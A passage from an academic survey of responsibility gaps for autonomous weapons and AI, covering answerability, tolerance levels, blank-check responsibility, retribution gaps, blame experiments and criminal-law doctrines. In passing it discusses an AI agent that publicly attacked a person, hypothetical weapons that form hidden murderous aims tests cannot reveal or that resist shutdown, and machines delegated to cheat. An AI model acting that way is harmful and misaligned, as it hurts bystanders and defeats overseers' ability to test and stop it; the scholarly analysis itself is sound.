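Either way, the commander is answerable on Himmelreich's account. She owes others an explanation of why she gave the order, and perhaps an apology. He leaves open whether she is blameworthy, which depends on the evidence she had, the duties of her role, and whether she was negligent or reckless. But he thinks she will probably meet the knowledge condition. Nobody distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate targets perfectly, armies test new weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and we expect people to foresee more when lives are at stake.

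### A thousand missions

A commander can know a lot about errors that she cannot individually predict. Suppose that a weapon has a 0.5% chance of making a wrongful strike on each mission, independently of the other missions. On any single mission, the commander can reasonably expect no wrongful strike. Over 1,000 missions, she should expect about five, although nobody can say which missions will go wrong. The chance of at least one wrongful strike over those missions is 99.3% (1 − 0.995^1000).

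The whole campaign is much more like Random Killing than a single mission is. A general who orders 1,000 missions can be almost certain that somebody will be wrongly attacked, without knowing who. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they guarantee nothing about the particular case. But if the general expected five wrongful strikes, it would be strange for him to plead ignorance after the third.

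The example also shows that responsibility can differ along the chain of command. If a different officer launches each mission, each takes a one-in-200 risk, and most will never see anything go wrong. The general's decision made wrongful strikes nearly inevitable, so he has more to explain than the officer whose weapon happened to make one.

### When the error rate drifts

The calculation assumes a constant error rate, which a weapon that learns in use may not have. If the rate fell steadily from 0.5% to 0.1% over the campaign, the general should have expected about three wrongful strikes. If it rose steadily to 2.5%, he should have expected about fifteen. He may have no idea at the start which will happen.

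He still knows that at least one wrongful strike is about 95% likely, even if the weapon improves. He also knows that the weapon is learning, so the test results will become less reliable as the campaign goes on. But he no longer knows the size of the risk, which he needs to know to judge whether it is worth taking. This uncertainty does little to reduce his answerability. It matters more to whether he deserves blame, because he might have approved the campaign on figures that were accurate at the time.

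Counting the errors would help, but slowly. With an error rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 missions will pass without a wrongful strike. If the rate has doubled to 1%, the chance is still 37%. A clean record over 100 missions is therefore weak evidence that the error rate has not doubled.

The army has better ways to find out. It could switch off learning during missions, retest the weapon at intervals, or ground it after a set number of errors. A general who could have taken these precautions and did not is at fault for his own ignorance, as John is when he walks past the sign that warns him about the treadmill. If no such precaution is possible, the general knows he is taking a risk of unknown size and has to justify taking it.

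A drift in the kind of error is harder to deal with. Porter describes a care-home robot that helps residents stand and adapts its pressure and speed to each of them. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists. Nobody could have predicted this cause, but anyone can foresee that a machine that lifts frail people might hurt one of them. The manager would have a much better excuse if the robot had learned to do something harmful unrelated to lifting.

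Himmelreich asks but does not say how improbable a particular outcome can be and still form part of a probabilistic outcome that the commander controls. His definition seems to set no limit, because even the strangest result of a mission would not have happened without the order. Any limit must come from the knowledge condition, which can still excuse a deployer for harms of a kind she had no reason to expect.

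### Does it matter if the weapon has its own ends?

The drone in Himmelreich's surrender case makes an error of belief, because it takes the soldiers for legitimate targets. Sparrow's aircraft makes what Himmelreich calls an error of intent, because it means to kill people it should not kill. He argues that the type of error makes no difference to the commander's control. When she sent out the weapon, she took the risk that it would go wrong, whether through its beliefs or its intentions.

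This works if the weapon does harm only when somebody sends it out. But Himmelreich's definition also requires that the harm would not have occurred without the order, and a weapon that chooses its own ends might not wait for one. A drone switched on and standing by at an airfield might form the aim of avenging some destroyed robots, take off on its own and attack a group of prisoners. Even if the commander had been about to order a patrol, the attack would have happened without her order. Himmelreich's argument then does not show that she had control, though she may still have had it, because the definition gives only a sufficient condition.

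The argument may still work if it is applied to the earlier decision to deploy the drone. Himmelreich understands "order" broadly and limits his claim to commanders who have a real choice about deployment and for whom only deployment carries the risk. If the drone can do nothing until somebody arms it and switches it on, the harm depends on that decision, however independently the drone behaves afterwards. The person who switched it on then has the control the definition requires, provided she could have refused and neither the drone nor anyone else would have switched it on instead.

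If the commander's predecessor activated the drone, his decision is the one to examine. The commander may still have control if she can shut it down, since leaving it running is also a choice. The operator of MJ Rathbun had this kind of control. Whether or not he could have foreseen the attack on Shambaugh, he could have stopped the agent once the post was public, but he left it running for six more days.

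Control over deployment does not establish a commander's responsibility if the drone can resist being shut down and nobody now in charge activated it. It also fails if several commanders released weapons independently and any one of the weapons would have killed the same prisoners, because no single commander's decision made the difference. Himmelreich sets aside cases of this second kind by assuming that commanders have separate domains. These cases resemble the problem of many hands more than a responsibility gap, since the commanders together could have prevented the deaths.

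Whether a weapon can choose its own ends also affects what the deployer knows. In the earlier example, errors occurred at random across the missions. Suppose instead that there is a 0.5% chance that the weapon has formed a murderous aim and will make a wrongful strike on every mission, and that otherwise it will make none. If nobody intervened, the expected number of wrongful strikes over 1,000 missions would still be five, but the chance of at least one would fall from 99.3% to 0.5%. The general could no longer say that wrongful strikes were practically certain.

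Tests might not reveal such an aim. If the weapon's aim is to kill prisoners, a thousand test missions on which nobody surrenders will show nothing wrong. On the other hand, the general could prevent nearly all later massacres by grounding the weapon after the first, whereas grounding a weapon that makes scattered mistakes would also end its useful work. A hidden software fault could produce the same pattern in a weapon with no ends of its own. Himmelreich is right that errors of intent need no separate rule, but people may have less reason to expect them, and if so, the commander has a better excuse.

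### How many errors are acceptable?

If deployers are responsible for taking risks, they need to know which risks they may take. Simpson and Müller address this with a tolerance level, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its cost, its value and who would suffer if it failed. They begin with a bridge designed for vehicles of up to five tons. If somebody drives a seven-ton truck across and it collapses, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder used too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge falls after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because making it strong enough to survive would have used resources that could do more good elsewhere.

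We can't judge from a single failure whether some products are reliable enough. Suppose the malaria drug mefloquine is reliable enough only if it causes hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. If a patient, Andy, hallucinates, somebody has to count the other cases to find out whether the drug meets that standard. Simpson and Müller think the company that sold the drug may owe Andy compensation even if it was right to sell it.

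Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. If a small number of errors is morally permissible, a weapon might kill some non-combatants without anyone being to blame. They call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". But as with the carefully tested cancer program, this is not the kind of gap that troubled Matthias and Sparrow, because nobody ought to be blamed.

Simpson and Müller set two requirements. The weapon must expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. Minimising the total number of deaths is not enough. In an example they take from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce this to 11 deaths by making 19 million people much safer, but it seems unfair to the other million,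 who would become five times more likely to die.

Simpson and Müller compare it with a policy that removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, which leaves about ten deaths. This policy is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than before. They argue that replacing soldiers with sufficiently accurate weapons would have a similar effect. The soldiers would escape the danger of combat altogether, and the enemy's civilians would also be safer, though to a lesser degree.

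Suppose that human crews in the invented campaign would have made wrongful strikes on 0.8% of the same missions, or about eight in all. A weapon that makes about five meets the first requirement. It meets the second only if the army could not reasonably have made it more accurate. If the weapon's error rate then drifted upwards and it made fifteen wrongful strikes, it would fail the first requirement, and whoever kept it flying without checking would probably be to blame.

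The comparison assumes that human crews would have flown the same number of missions. If an army would have flown 1,000 missions with crews but flies 3,000 with the weapon because no pilots are in danger, it should expect about fifteen wrongful strikes instead of eight, even though the weapon is more accurate. Simpson and Müller acknowledge a similar worry, that such weapons may make it too easy to go to war.

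They conjecture that this scheme stops applying once a system can decide on its own ends, because its engineers and operators then lose the influence that would make them responsible for its actions. This is hard to reconcile with their view that adults who arm children are responsible for the killings that follow. A better explanation is that a tolerance level can only be set for a specified task. Engineers can measure how often a weapon fails to attack the right targets, but if it may take up some other aim, nobody can say in advance what would count as success or which failures to test for. That is a reason not to deploy the weapon, and it does not excuse someone who knows this and deploys it anyway.

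### The blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, propose instead that someone agree in advance to be responsible for whatever autonomous weapons do. A president or general would accept blame and punishment as a condition of holding office. This "blank check" responsibility, as they call it, would bind the officeholder even if nothing except the agreement connected her with what the weapons did. On their view, nobody should deploy the weapons unless someone is willing to accept these terms.

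They compare her with a ship's captain, who takes the blame for her officers' conduct because that is part of the job. They concede that the arrangement partly resembles scapegoating, but think informed consent makes it fair. She would also get the credit if the weapons did something admirable.

Champagne and Tonkens intend their proposal for robots that choose their own ends. They reject the idea of solving the problem by programming robots to obey, because obedient robots are not the kind that worried Sparrow.

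But accepting blame does not make a person deserve it. Suppose a court allowed a mother to serve her son's prison sentence for burglary. Even if she agreed freely and knew what prison was like, she would not deserve to be there. A general who took every reasonable precaution before her weapon killed some prisoners does not deserve blame either, because agreeing to accept it did not make her careless or cruel. If she was careless, she deserves blame whether or not she agreed. Her agreement is therefore either not enough to justify blaming her or not needed.

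### Taking responsibility at will

Kiener (2025), who has criticised the blank check on these grounds, defends a more modest version of the idea. He argues that "taking responsibility" could be a normative power, a power to change what people owe each other simply by communicating the intention to do so. If you promise to help a friend move house, for example, you are obliged to help because you said you would. In the same way, someone could make herself answerable for harm done by an AI system.

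This is more plausible for answerability than for blameworthiness because answerability consists of duties, which people can take on voluntarily. They can also owe an explanation without being at fault, like the scientist who broke the tube of poison. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

A person can also take responsibility after the harm, as MJ Rathbun's operator seems to have done when he came forward and apologised. It helped that he had set up the agent. An apology to Shambaugh from a stranger would have been worth little, because a stranger could neither explain what had happened nor prevent it from happening again. The power to take responsibility is most useful to people who already had some part in making or using the machine, and many of them may be answerable even if they don't use it. Kiener himself argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility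 rather than a gap.

Champagne and Tonkens could still defend part of their proposal. A general who agrees to answer for a weapon might also take on a duty to watch over it. A neighbour who happens to see a toddler near a pond might be excused for looking away for a minute, but a babysitter would not be. Similarly, a general who had promised to monitor the weapon would be to blame for missing a warning sign that others could innocently overlook. But she would deserve the blame because she had broken her promise, not because she had agreed to be blamed.

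The threat of punishment might also make the general more careful before the weapons are deployed. That is a reason to have the rule, but it does not show that everyone punished under it deserves to be. The officer in Sparrow's argument also had the complaint that the punishment was undeserved. The general's consent answers only part of that complaint, because she can still say that she did nothing wrong even though the punishment did not take her by surprise.

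### The moral gambit

In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard applied the same idea to unpredictable weapons. As Chomanski (2023) explains in *A Moral Bind?*, they would ask the people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon to accept responsibility for effects that nobody intended or predicted. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a "moral gambit", because these people hope nothing will go wrong but agree to be responsible if it does. They would permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons. They also want decision-makers to understand the weapon well, assess how predictable it is, and use it only when a comparison of risks and benefits justifies it.

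These safeguards account for much of the person's responsibility. Someone who has studied a weapon's error rate and decides to use it has knowingly taken a risk. On Himmelreich's view, they are responsible for taking that risk without any special act of acceptance. Accepting responsibility mainly makes it clear who made the decision and what they knew. If the risk was unreasonable, they deserve blame for taking it. If it was reasonable, they owe an explanation, and perhaps compensation, but accepting the gambit does not make them blameworthy.

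Consent is much weaker if the weapon chooses its own ends. Champagne and Tonkens compare their general with people who give informed consent to take part in medical research, but those people learn the known risks before they agree, and the risks are mainly to themselves. The general would be accepting blame for harm to others, and if nobody knows what aims the weapon might form, nobody can tell her what she is agreeing to answer for. Her consent is therefore least informed in the cases for which Champagne and Tonkens designed the blank check. She can still promise to explain and to pay, since people sometimes make open-ended promises, but she cannot make the weapon's murderous decision her own by agreeing in advance to take the blame.

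Chomanski has a more practical doubt. He thinks armies have little incentive to hold anyone to such an agreement. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon called it a tragic mistake but punished nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report which found that, in the American military justice system, commanders decide whether cases go to trial, even though their own conduct may come into question. The Kabul strike did not depend on a machine choosing its targets, and the army knew which military personnel had taken part in the decision.

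## From 2016 on: what kind of responsibility is missing

Chomanski worries that armies will let responsible people go unpunished. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher (2016) is concerned instead with cases where people want someone punished but nobody deserves it. He calls this a retribution gap.

Danaher starts from psychological evidence that people readily see an agent behind events, will punish someone who breaks a group's rules even at a cost to themselves, and tend to match the punishment to the wrong and to the offender's degree of blame. As robots take over more tasks, they will cause more harm, and people will look for a culprit. But Danaher thinks people will often find no suitable one. Robots lack the mental capacities that blame requires. Their makers will usually not have intended the harm or been reckless or grossly negligent, and he considers ordinary negligence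 too slight a fault for retributive punishment. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, object that the psychological evidence is mixed, because many studies suggest that people punish for social purposes.

Danaher uses "autonomy" to mean how much a robot can do without human input. A landmine has very little and a driverless car has a lot. He thinks that enough of this operational independence can break the link between makers and harm, so that the makers are not to blame. But he bases this on unpredictability, because machine learning produces behavior that the makers neither intended nor expected. He adds that any remaining blame would be slight and shared among large teams. The argument does not require robots to choose their own ends, and Danaher even allows that a robot might have nothing that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

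A retributivist, who thinks wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, could deny that there is any gap here, since nobody is escaping punishment if nobody deserves it. Danaher accepts this. His retribution gap is a mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. Villagers who want to punish a witch for a failed harvest also have a retribution gap, so the existence of one does not show that someone ought to be responsible.

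The gap could still do damage by leading people to find scapegoats or lose trust in the courts. One remedy would be to make company executives responsible for their robots as commanders are for their troops, but Danaher warns that this can produce scapegoats too. The United States, for example, executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that the desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone when there is no clear candidate for blame. He thinks people should take responsibility for that desire, much as they should for their implicit biases.

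### Punishing the robot

The Gradient's article argues that people could instead punish future military robots that feel no pain but can recognise moral considerations within their own line of work. Engineers would give these robots "machine guilt", a state that registers that the robot has done wrong, and how seriously, and makes it revise its judgments. Blame could then mark the act as wrong and get the robot to acknowledge it, as blame usually does. Destroying or disabling the robot to express condemnation could also deter others or restore trust, if human punishment does these things. The article counts the robot's lack of suffering as an advantage if suffering is only a means to those results.

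This would not satisfy a retributivist who thinks the point of punishment is to make wrongdoers suffer. The Gradient's article replies that we should distrust a mere wish to hurt wrongdoers.

A harder problem is that punishment may serve no purpose. The article concedes that engineers could build the robots to revise their judgments as soon as someone told them they had done wrong. A spam filter also changes when a user corrects it, but we don't call the correction a punishment. The robot would be a better candidate for blame if it really understood that killing prisoners is wrong. But then it would be blameworthy because of that understanding, and without it neither unpredictability nor a power to choose its own ends would be enough.

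If robots did reach that point, Simpson and Müller's tolerance levels would no longer settle every question about them. The Gradient's article describes a hypothetical battalion trained so well that it endangers civilians less than any previous force. If one of its soldiers commits a war crime, the battalion's good record does not excuse him. The same would be true of a robot that understood what it was doing.

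Danaher warns that a manufacturer could deflect blame from itself onto robots that lack this understanding, for example by designing them to look human.

### Four gaps

Retribution is only one thing that may be missing after a machine does harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four gaps. The paper does not sort the gaps by kind of autonomy, but its examples make this possible.

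| Gap | What is missing | Typical causes | Sense of autonomy it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | Behavior nobody could foresee; many contributors, each with an excuse | Unpredictability in some cases, neither in others |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to each other | Opaque programs, trade secrets | Neither |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain decisions to the public | Opaque programs, outsourcing | Neither |
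| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to prevent harm | Poor training, professional culture, pressure from superiors | Neither |

The culpability gap is the one that Matthias and Sparrow discussed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a case in which one company builds a car, another supplies its software, and a third supplies machine learning that also uses data from other people's driving. Government agencies set the car's standards and license its driver. If the car crashes, everyone involved may have a good excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented the crash. Machine learning makes this more likely, but bureaucracies and companies could produce the same result before learning machines existed. If some contributors were careless, the case is a problem of many hands rather than a culpability gap.

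Moral accountability, in their sense, is close to answerability. Their example is a doctor who uses an AI system to diagnose a patient and cannot explain how it reached its conclusion. She cannot explain it because the system is opaque, which is different from being unpredictable. If the system always gives the same output for the same scan, the doctor can run it once and predict exactly what the next run on that scan will produce, but she still cannot tell the patient why it produces that result.

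The doctor still owes the patient an explanation, so someone is answerable. She can say why she trusted the system, how often it is right and what other evidence she considered, but she lacks the means to answer fully. This is a serious problem for the patient, but not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, in which no one is responsible.

Public accountability is officials' duty to explain themselves to citizens. When a caseworker decided who received welfare, a claimant could ask her for reasons. Once an agency automates the decision, much of the discretion moves to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who supply the data. Many of them work for private companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems in some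 American states. A program with only fixed rules could cause this accountability gap if the contractor kept the rules secret.

Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain goals and prevent harm. A gap arises when people do not recognise this duty or are not able or motivated to fulfil it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes that her product benefits the public and that its effects on users' privacy are not her concern. Another is a soldier who knows the law of war but has had too little training on a new weapon to resist pressure to misuse it. The machine's autonomy has little to do with either case. The manager may well deserve blame for her ignorance, so a gap in active responsibility can exist without a gap in culpability.

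None of the four gaps that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe requires a machine that chooses its own ends, so most of their concerns do not depend on Sparrow's reason for excusing the officer. Three of the gaps would remain even if engineers could predict everything a machine did.

### A lack of control?

In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that there are no responsibility gaps. When a machine causes harm, they say, either nobody is to blame because it was an accident, or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine's actions possible.

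Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, also claim that the very idea of a gap is incoherent. They define it as a case in which a machine or an organisation does something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They argue as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
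3. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone.

A gap would require fitting blame that nobody can receive, which the conclusion rules out.

Sparrow can reject their definition. He claims that armies may fight only in ways that leave someone who can be responsible for the deaths, and he can hold this without saying that blame is fitting whenever an autonomous weapon kills. It is coherent to say that a particular way of fighting fails his requirement. Similarly, if a bank requires a guarantor for every loan and nobody can act as guarantor, the rule still makes sense, and under it the bank must not lend.

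Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about why people believe in gaps. After something terrible happens, people easily assume that somebody must be to blame. They also tend to compare the machine with a human adult, as Sparrow and Himmelreich do, which Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the "anthropomorphic mistake". A machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child, whom we do not blame either.

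They think the real problem is a "control gap". An agent has one if the control it exercises falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. Alcohol impairs this ability, so a drunk driver exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A careful driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes may do just as much harm without having a control gap. Current machines do not respond to moral reasons, but engineers can build them to behave as though they did.

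Control here means the machine's control, whereas the control condition for responsibility concerns what people control. A control gap can also exist when the machine is predictable and has no ends of its own. The Uber car in Tempe arguably had a control gap, because it could not brake automatically in an emergency.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue that the people who make and regulate machines have a duty to close control gaps. They could do this through human oversight, safety engineering or social controls, or by giving machines moral agency. This focus on preventing harm is useful whatever one thinks about blame. But it still involves responsibility, because somebody must have the duty and may be to blame for neglecting it.

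It also leaves open how much risk is acceptable. Simpson and Müller tried to answer this with their tolerance levels, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that answer comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers have standards of reasonable care for bridges, but people still disagree about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. The difficulty is greatest when a machine passes every test and then does a kind of harm nobody had thought of. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call this harm an accident if the risk was acceptable, but nobody could have assessed that risk beforehand.

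### Should anyone worry about gaps?

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) challenges those who fear such gaps to say when they occur and why they matter, without denying that they might exist.

Königs illustrates the first challenge with an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle. Once she has sent it out, she can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly responsible, even though the vehicle was independent and unpredictable. He concludes that a gap can arise only if the harm did not result from carelessness or malice. He then asks what conduct would deserve blame if a conventional machine did the harm, yet could be excused because the machine was autonomous.

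This is a good question to put to Matthias, because the manufacturers in his argument can plead only that they took reasonable care, and that plea would also excuse them if the machine were conventional. Sparrow has a better answer if the gap he describes is the share of responsibility that a human soldier would have borne. When a machine kills for reasons of its own, nobody bears that share, even if the officer was not careless and so does not need the machine's autonomy as an excuse.

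Königs's second challenge is partly a reply to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, who fear that people who can legitimately avoid blame will have less reason to prevent harm. He answers that gaps do not protect careless people, because anyone who skips the safety tests can still face blame, demands for compensation and punishment. People therefore still have an incentive to take care. But incentives work poorly if nobody knows how much care is enough, and for new kinds of machine there may be no settled answer about which tests a reasonable engineer would run.

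Königs also rejects Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths. An army can spare civilians, keep unintended harm proportionate and use the least harmful means available, whether or not anyone is responsible for what its weapons do. If the concern is respect for the dead, he suggests that governments could build monuments to them, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them. This does not fully answer Sparrow's point about the victims' relatives, because they would not learn from a monument who decided on the attack or why.

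Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that Königs cannot accept that gaps exist and also deny that they are a problem. On this view, a harmless responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne has a point if a gap means that someone ought to be responsible and nobody is. But Königs defines a gap only as the absence of a responsible person because of a machine's autonomy, and he says that if the definition made gaps problematic, he would deny that they exist, so the dispute is about what the word "gap" means. Danaher later argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some gaps are welcome.

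Champagne's other, more substantial argument responds to Königs, who asks the engineer to do "more to foresee and limit" what a robot does. Champagne objects that nobody can do this for a truly autonomous robot, and he insists that only a strict, "free-will-like" autonomy produces gaps. Yet when he defends the claim that people cannot be responsible for such robots, he relies on Matthias's lift, which is unpredictable but never departs from the aim people gave it. The lift has nothing like free will, so either it produces no gap or gaps do not require the strict autonomy he describes.

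Champagne also compares autonomous robots with a gun in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys who choose their own direction. He doubts that we could hold a police officer responsible for where such a bullet went. But an officer who knew about the bullets and fired them in a crowded street would be reckless. The detective in the film throws the gun away, as a careful person would. Champagne agrees that we could refuse to release such robots, or demand that those who release them answer for the results.

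### Whom people blame

Danaher's argument depends on how people assign blame, which psychologists can test, though their experiments cannot show who deserves it. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, Pamela Hinds and colleagues found that people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failed task. It is hard to see how a robot's appearance could affect how much blame it deserves.

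Several studies find that robots attract more blame when they seem to act independently. Kim and Hinds found this for a delivery robot, even when this independence did not directly contribute to the outcome. Danaher adds that people blamed the robot less if it explained what it was doing. *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction can Impact the Intention* summarises a study by Furlough and colleagues in which people blamed humans most, then robots, then the environment. Robots received more blame when the researchers described them as autonomous than as non-autonomous, but still less than humans did. Both studies seem to have varied operational independence, since neither summary mentions robots that were harder to predict or that chose their own ends.

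People can also hold a robot to account in person. The Gradient's article describes an experiment in which participants had to find at least seven objects to win a game. The researchers made sure that everyone succeeded, but a robot called Robovie insisted that each person had found only five. Many participants argued with it, and 65% later said that it was at least somewhat accountable, which nobody said of a vending machine. 71% of participants believed Robovie was acting by itself, but the experimenters were secretly controlling it.

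Kneer and Christen tested Sparrow's example directly in a 2024 study. They recruited 398 people online and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or were not native speakers of the survey language. The remaining participants included 103 in the United States, 87 in Japan and 117 in Germany. In their version, a general sends the aircraft to attack a metal factory, and the pilot bombs the surrendering soldiers. Participants were randomly assigned to read that the pilot was either an experienced human or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". They rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how causally and morally responsible the pilot and the general were.

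Participants considered the bombing about equally wrong whether a human or a machine carried it out, and the small difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.207). Ratings varied slightly between countries. Kneer and Christen also found that people were quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible and partly excused humans who worked with it.

These results count against Sparrow's assumption that people would hesitate to call a robot morally responsible. They also make Danaher's retribution gap look less likely, since people who blame the machine have found a target. But if the general is in fact responsible for sending the machine, these people are excusing him too readily.

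The study does not show which sense of autonomy led people to excuse him. A human pilot can also make his own decisions, so the two versions differed more in the kind of agent flying the aircraft than in how autonomous that agent was. To isolate choice of ends, researchers would have to compare two machines that did the same thing, one for the general's purposes and one for its own. They would also have to tell participants how predictable each machine was.

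A 2026 conference abstract, *In the loop, out of sync*, reports two experiments that varied human oversight. In both, an AI system in a hospital wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants judged the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

The first experiment, with 260 participants, compared three arrangements: a human had to authorise each decision, could intervene when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The system received about the same amount of blame in all three. Ratings of the humans differed little between the first two arrangements, but removing human oversight changed ratings of the nurse by more than 1.39 standard deviations and those of the IT staff and the board by at least 0.73. Varying the system's operational independence thus changed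 people's judgments of the humans but not of the machine. In the studies of Kim and Hinds and of Furlough and colleagues, by contrast, independence increased the blame that robots received.

The second experiment, with 520 participants, added a test of "meaningful human control", the remedy that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci favour. The system must respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and likely effects. When the hospital's system failed these requirements, participants put more blame on the IT staff and the board. The effects were fairly small, accounting for about 2% and 3% of the variation in ratings once the other factors were set aside. Ratings of the nurse and the system hardly changed. This experiment varied how well people understood and guided the system, which is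 closer to varying its predictability, but people still chose its ends.

Delegation can also affect what people are willing to do. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported and had them delegate the reporting to a machine. People asked for more cheating when they could set the machine a broad goal, such as favouring profit over accuracy, than when they had to write explicit rules. They chose the goal either way, but left more of the method to the machine when the goal was broad. Setting a broad goal may make it easier to avoid thinking about how the machine will reach it. The study did not measure blame, but a person who chooses profit because he expects the machine to lie is as much to blame as if he had written the rule himself, since he chose the end and foresaw the means.

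## Law from 2016 to 2026: doctrines for each sense of autonomy

Criminal law has several doctrines for deciding when a person who delegates a crime to someone else is guilty of it. Jain (2016), in *Autonomous weapons systems*, asks who could be responsible under existing law for weapons whose conduct she calls "inherently unpredictable and dangerous". She thinks no single account of responsibility will cover everyone involved, from programmers to political leaders, and proposes overlapping criminal and civil responsibilities.

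*How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher 2017) explains Jain's distinction between two kinds of autonomy. A system has strong autonomy if it can act for internal reasons and in light of its own experience. It has emergent autonomy if its behavior depends on sensor data, which can be unpredictable, and on probabilistic reasoning that it uses to learn and correct errors.

Emergent autonomy is a source of unpredictability. Strong autonomy is close to what Sparrow had in mind, but it does not quite amount to choosing ends. A weapon might learn from experience that trucks near a certain bridge usually carry ammunition, and attack one for that reason, while still serving an aim its commander gave it. Köhler's "strong autonomy" is stricter, because it requires an agent to choose its objectives.

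### Using someone else as an instrument

Danaher illustrates the first doctrine, innocent agency, with a poisoning. Grace wants to kill her husband, so she mixes poison into the sugar and asks her ten-year-old son to put some in his father's tea. The boy does so, but he is innocent because he does not know what he is doing. Common-law systems treat the killing as Grace's crime.

Civil-law systems reach the same result through indirect perpetration. Section 25 of the German Criminal Code, which the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility* reproduces, makes a person liable as a principal for an offence committed "himself or through another". German lawyers call the person who pulls the strings the *Hintermann*, the man behind, and the person who carries out the act the *Vordermann*, the man in front. (Danaher's summary has the two terms the wrong way round.)

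The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries war crimes, also recognises this form of guilt. In a 2008 decision quoted by the Case Matrix Network, its judges said that the man in front will typically have an excuse, such as a mistaken belief, duress or a lack of capacity for blame. A machine that is only a minimal agent would lack that capacity. But the wording in the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, is committing a crime "through another person", according to the text in the University of Nottingham's *Criminal responsibility of legal persons*. A weapon is not a person, so lawyers can apply the doctrine to it only by analogy.

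Both doctrines traditionally require that the person behind the act intended the crime or knew that the other would commit it. Grace meets this requirement, and so does an officer who launches a weapon towards prisoners knowing that it will kill them, even if the weapon has its own reasons for killing them.

Two changes to the story show the limits of the doctrines. Suppose Grace puts ordinary sugar on the table and her son, who is angry with his father, fetches rat poison instead. He may be too young to be guilty of murder, but Grace did not use him to commit one. The son's act corresponds to that of a machine that adopts a murderous aim its deployer did not foresee. Now suppose Grace wishes her husband no harm, but keeps sugar and poison in identical unlabelled jars and sends the boy to fetch the sugar anyway. He picks the wrong jar. Grace took an appalling risk, but she is not a perpetrator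 through her son, because she neither intended the death nor knew it would happen. A deployer who releases an unpredictable weapon may be in the same position.

German lawyers also recognise control through an organisation. A document published by the ICC traces the idea to the legal theorist Claus Roxin. German law had traditionally allowed indirect perpetration only where the person who carried out the crime was innocent. Roxin argued that someone at the top of an organised power structure can control a crime even when the subordinate who carries it out is fully responsible. The usual explanation is that subordinates are interchangeable, so if one refuses, another will do the job.

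Ambos, in *Command responsibility and Organisationsherrschaft*, doubts that subordinates are interchangeable when it matters. If an East German border guard had refused to shoot, the refugee would have been over the wall before a replacement arrived. Drones may not fit Roxin's theory any better, even though an army can own hundreds of identical ones, because identical drones share their faults. If a software fault makes one drone fail to carry out an order, its replacement may well fail too. A commander can also be certain that some drone will carry out his order without knowing that it will attack civilians.

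Ambos quotes an interview in which the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet tried to distance himself from his secret police. Pinochet said that the head of the army asks what is to happen, while how it happens is a question for the chief of intelligence. A deployer who blames a machine's choice of subgoals makes much the same excuse, which is a poor one if the deployer knew what methods to expect.

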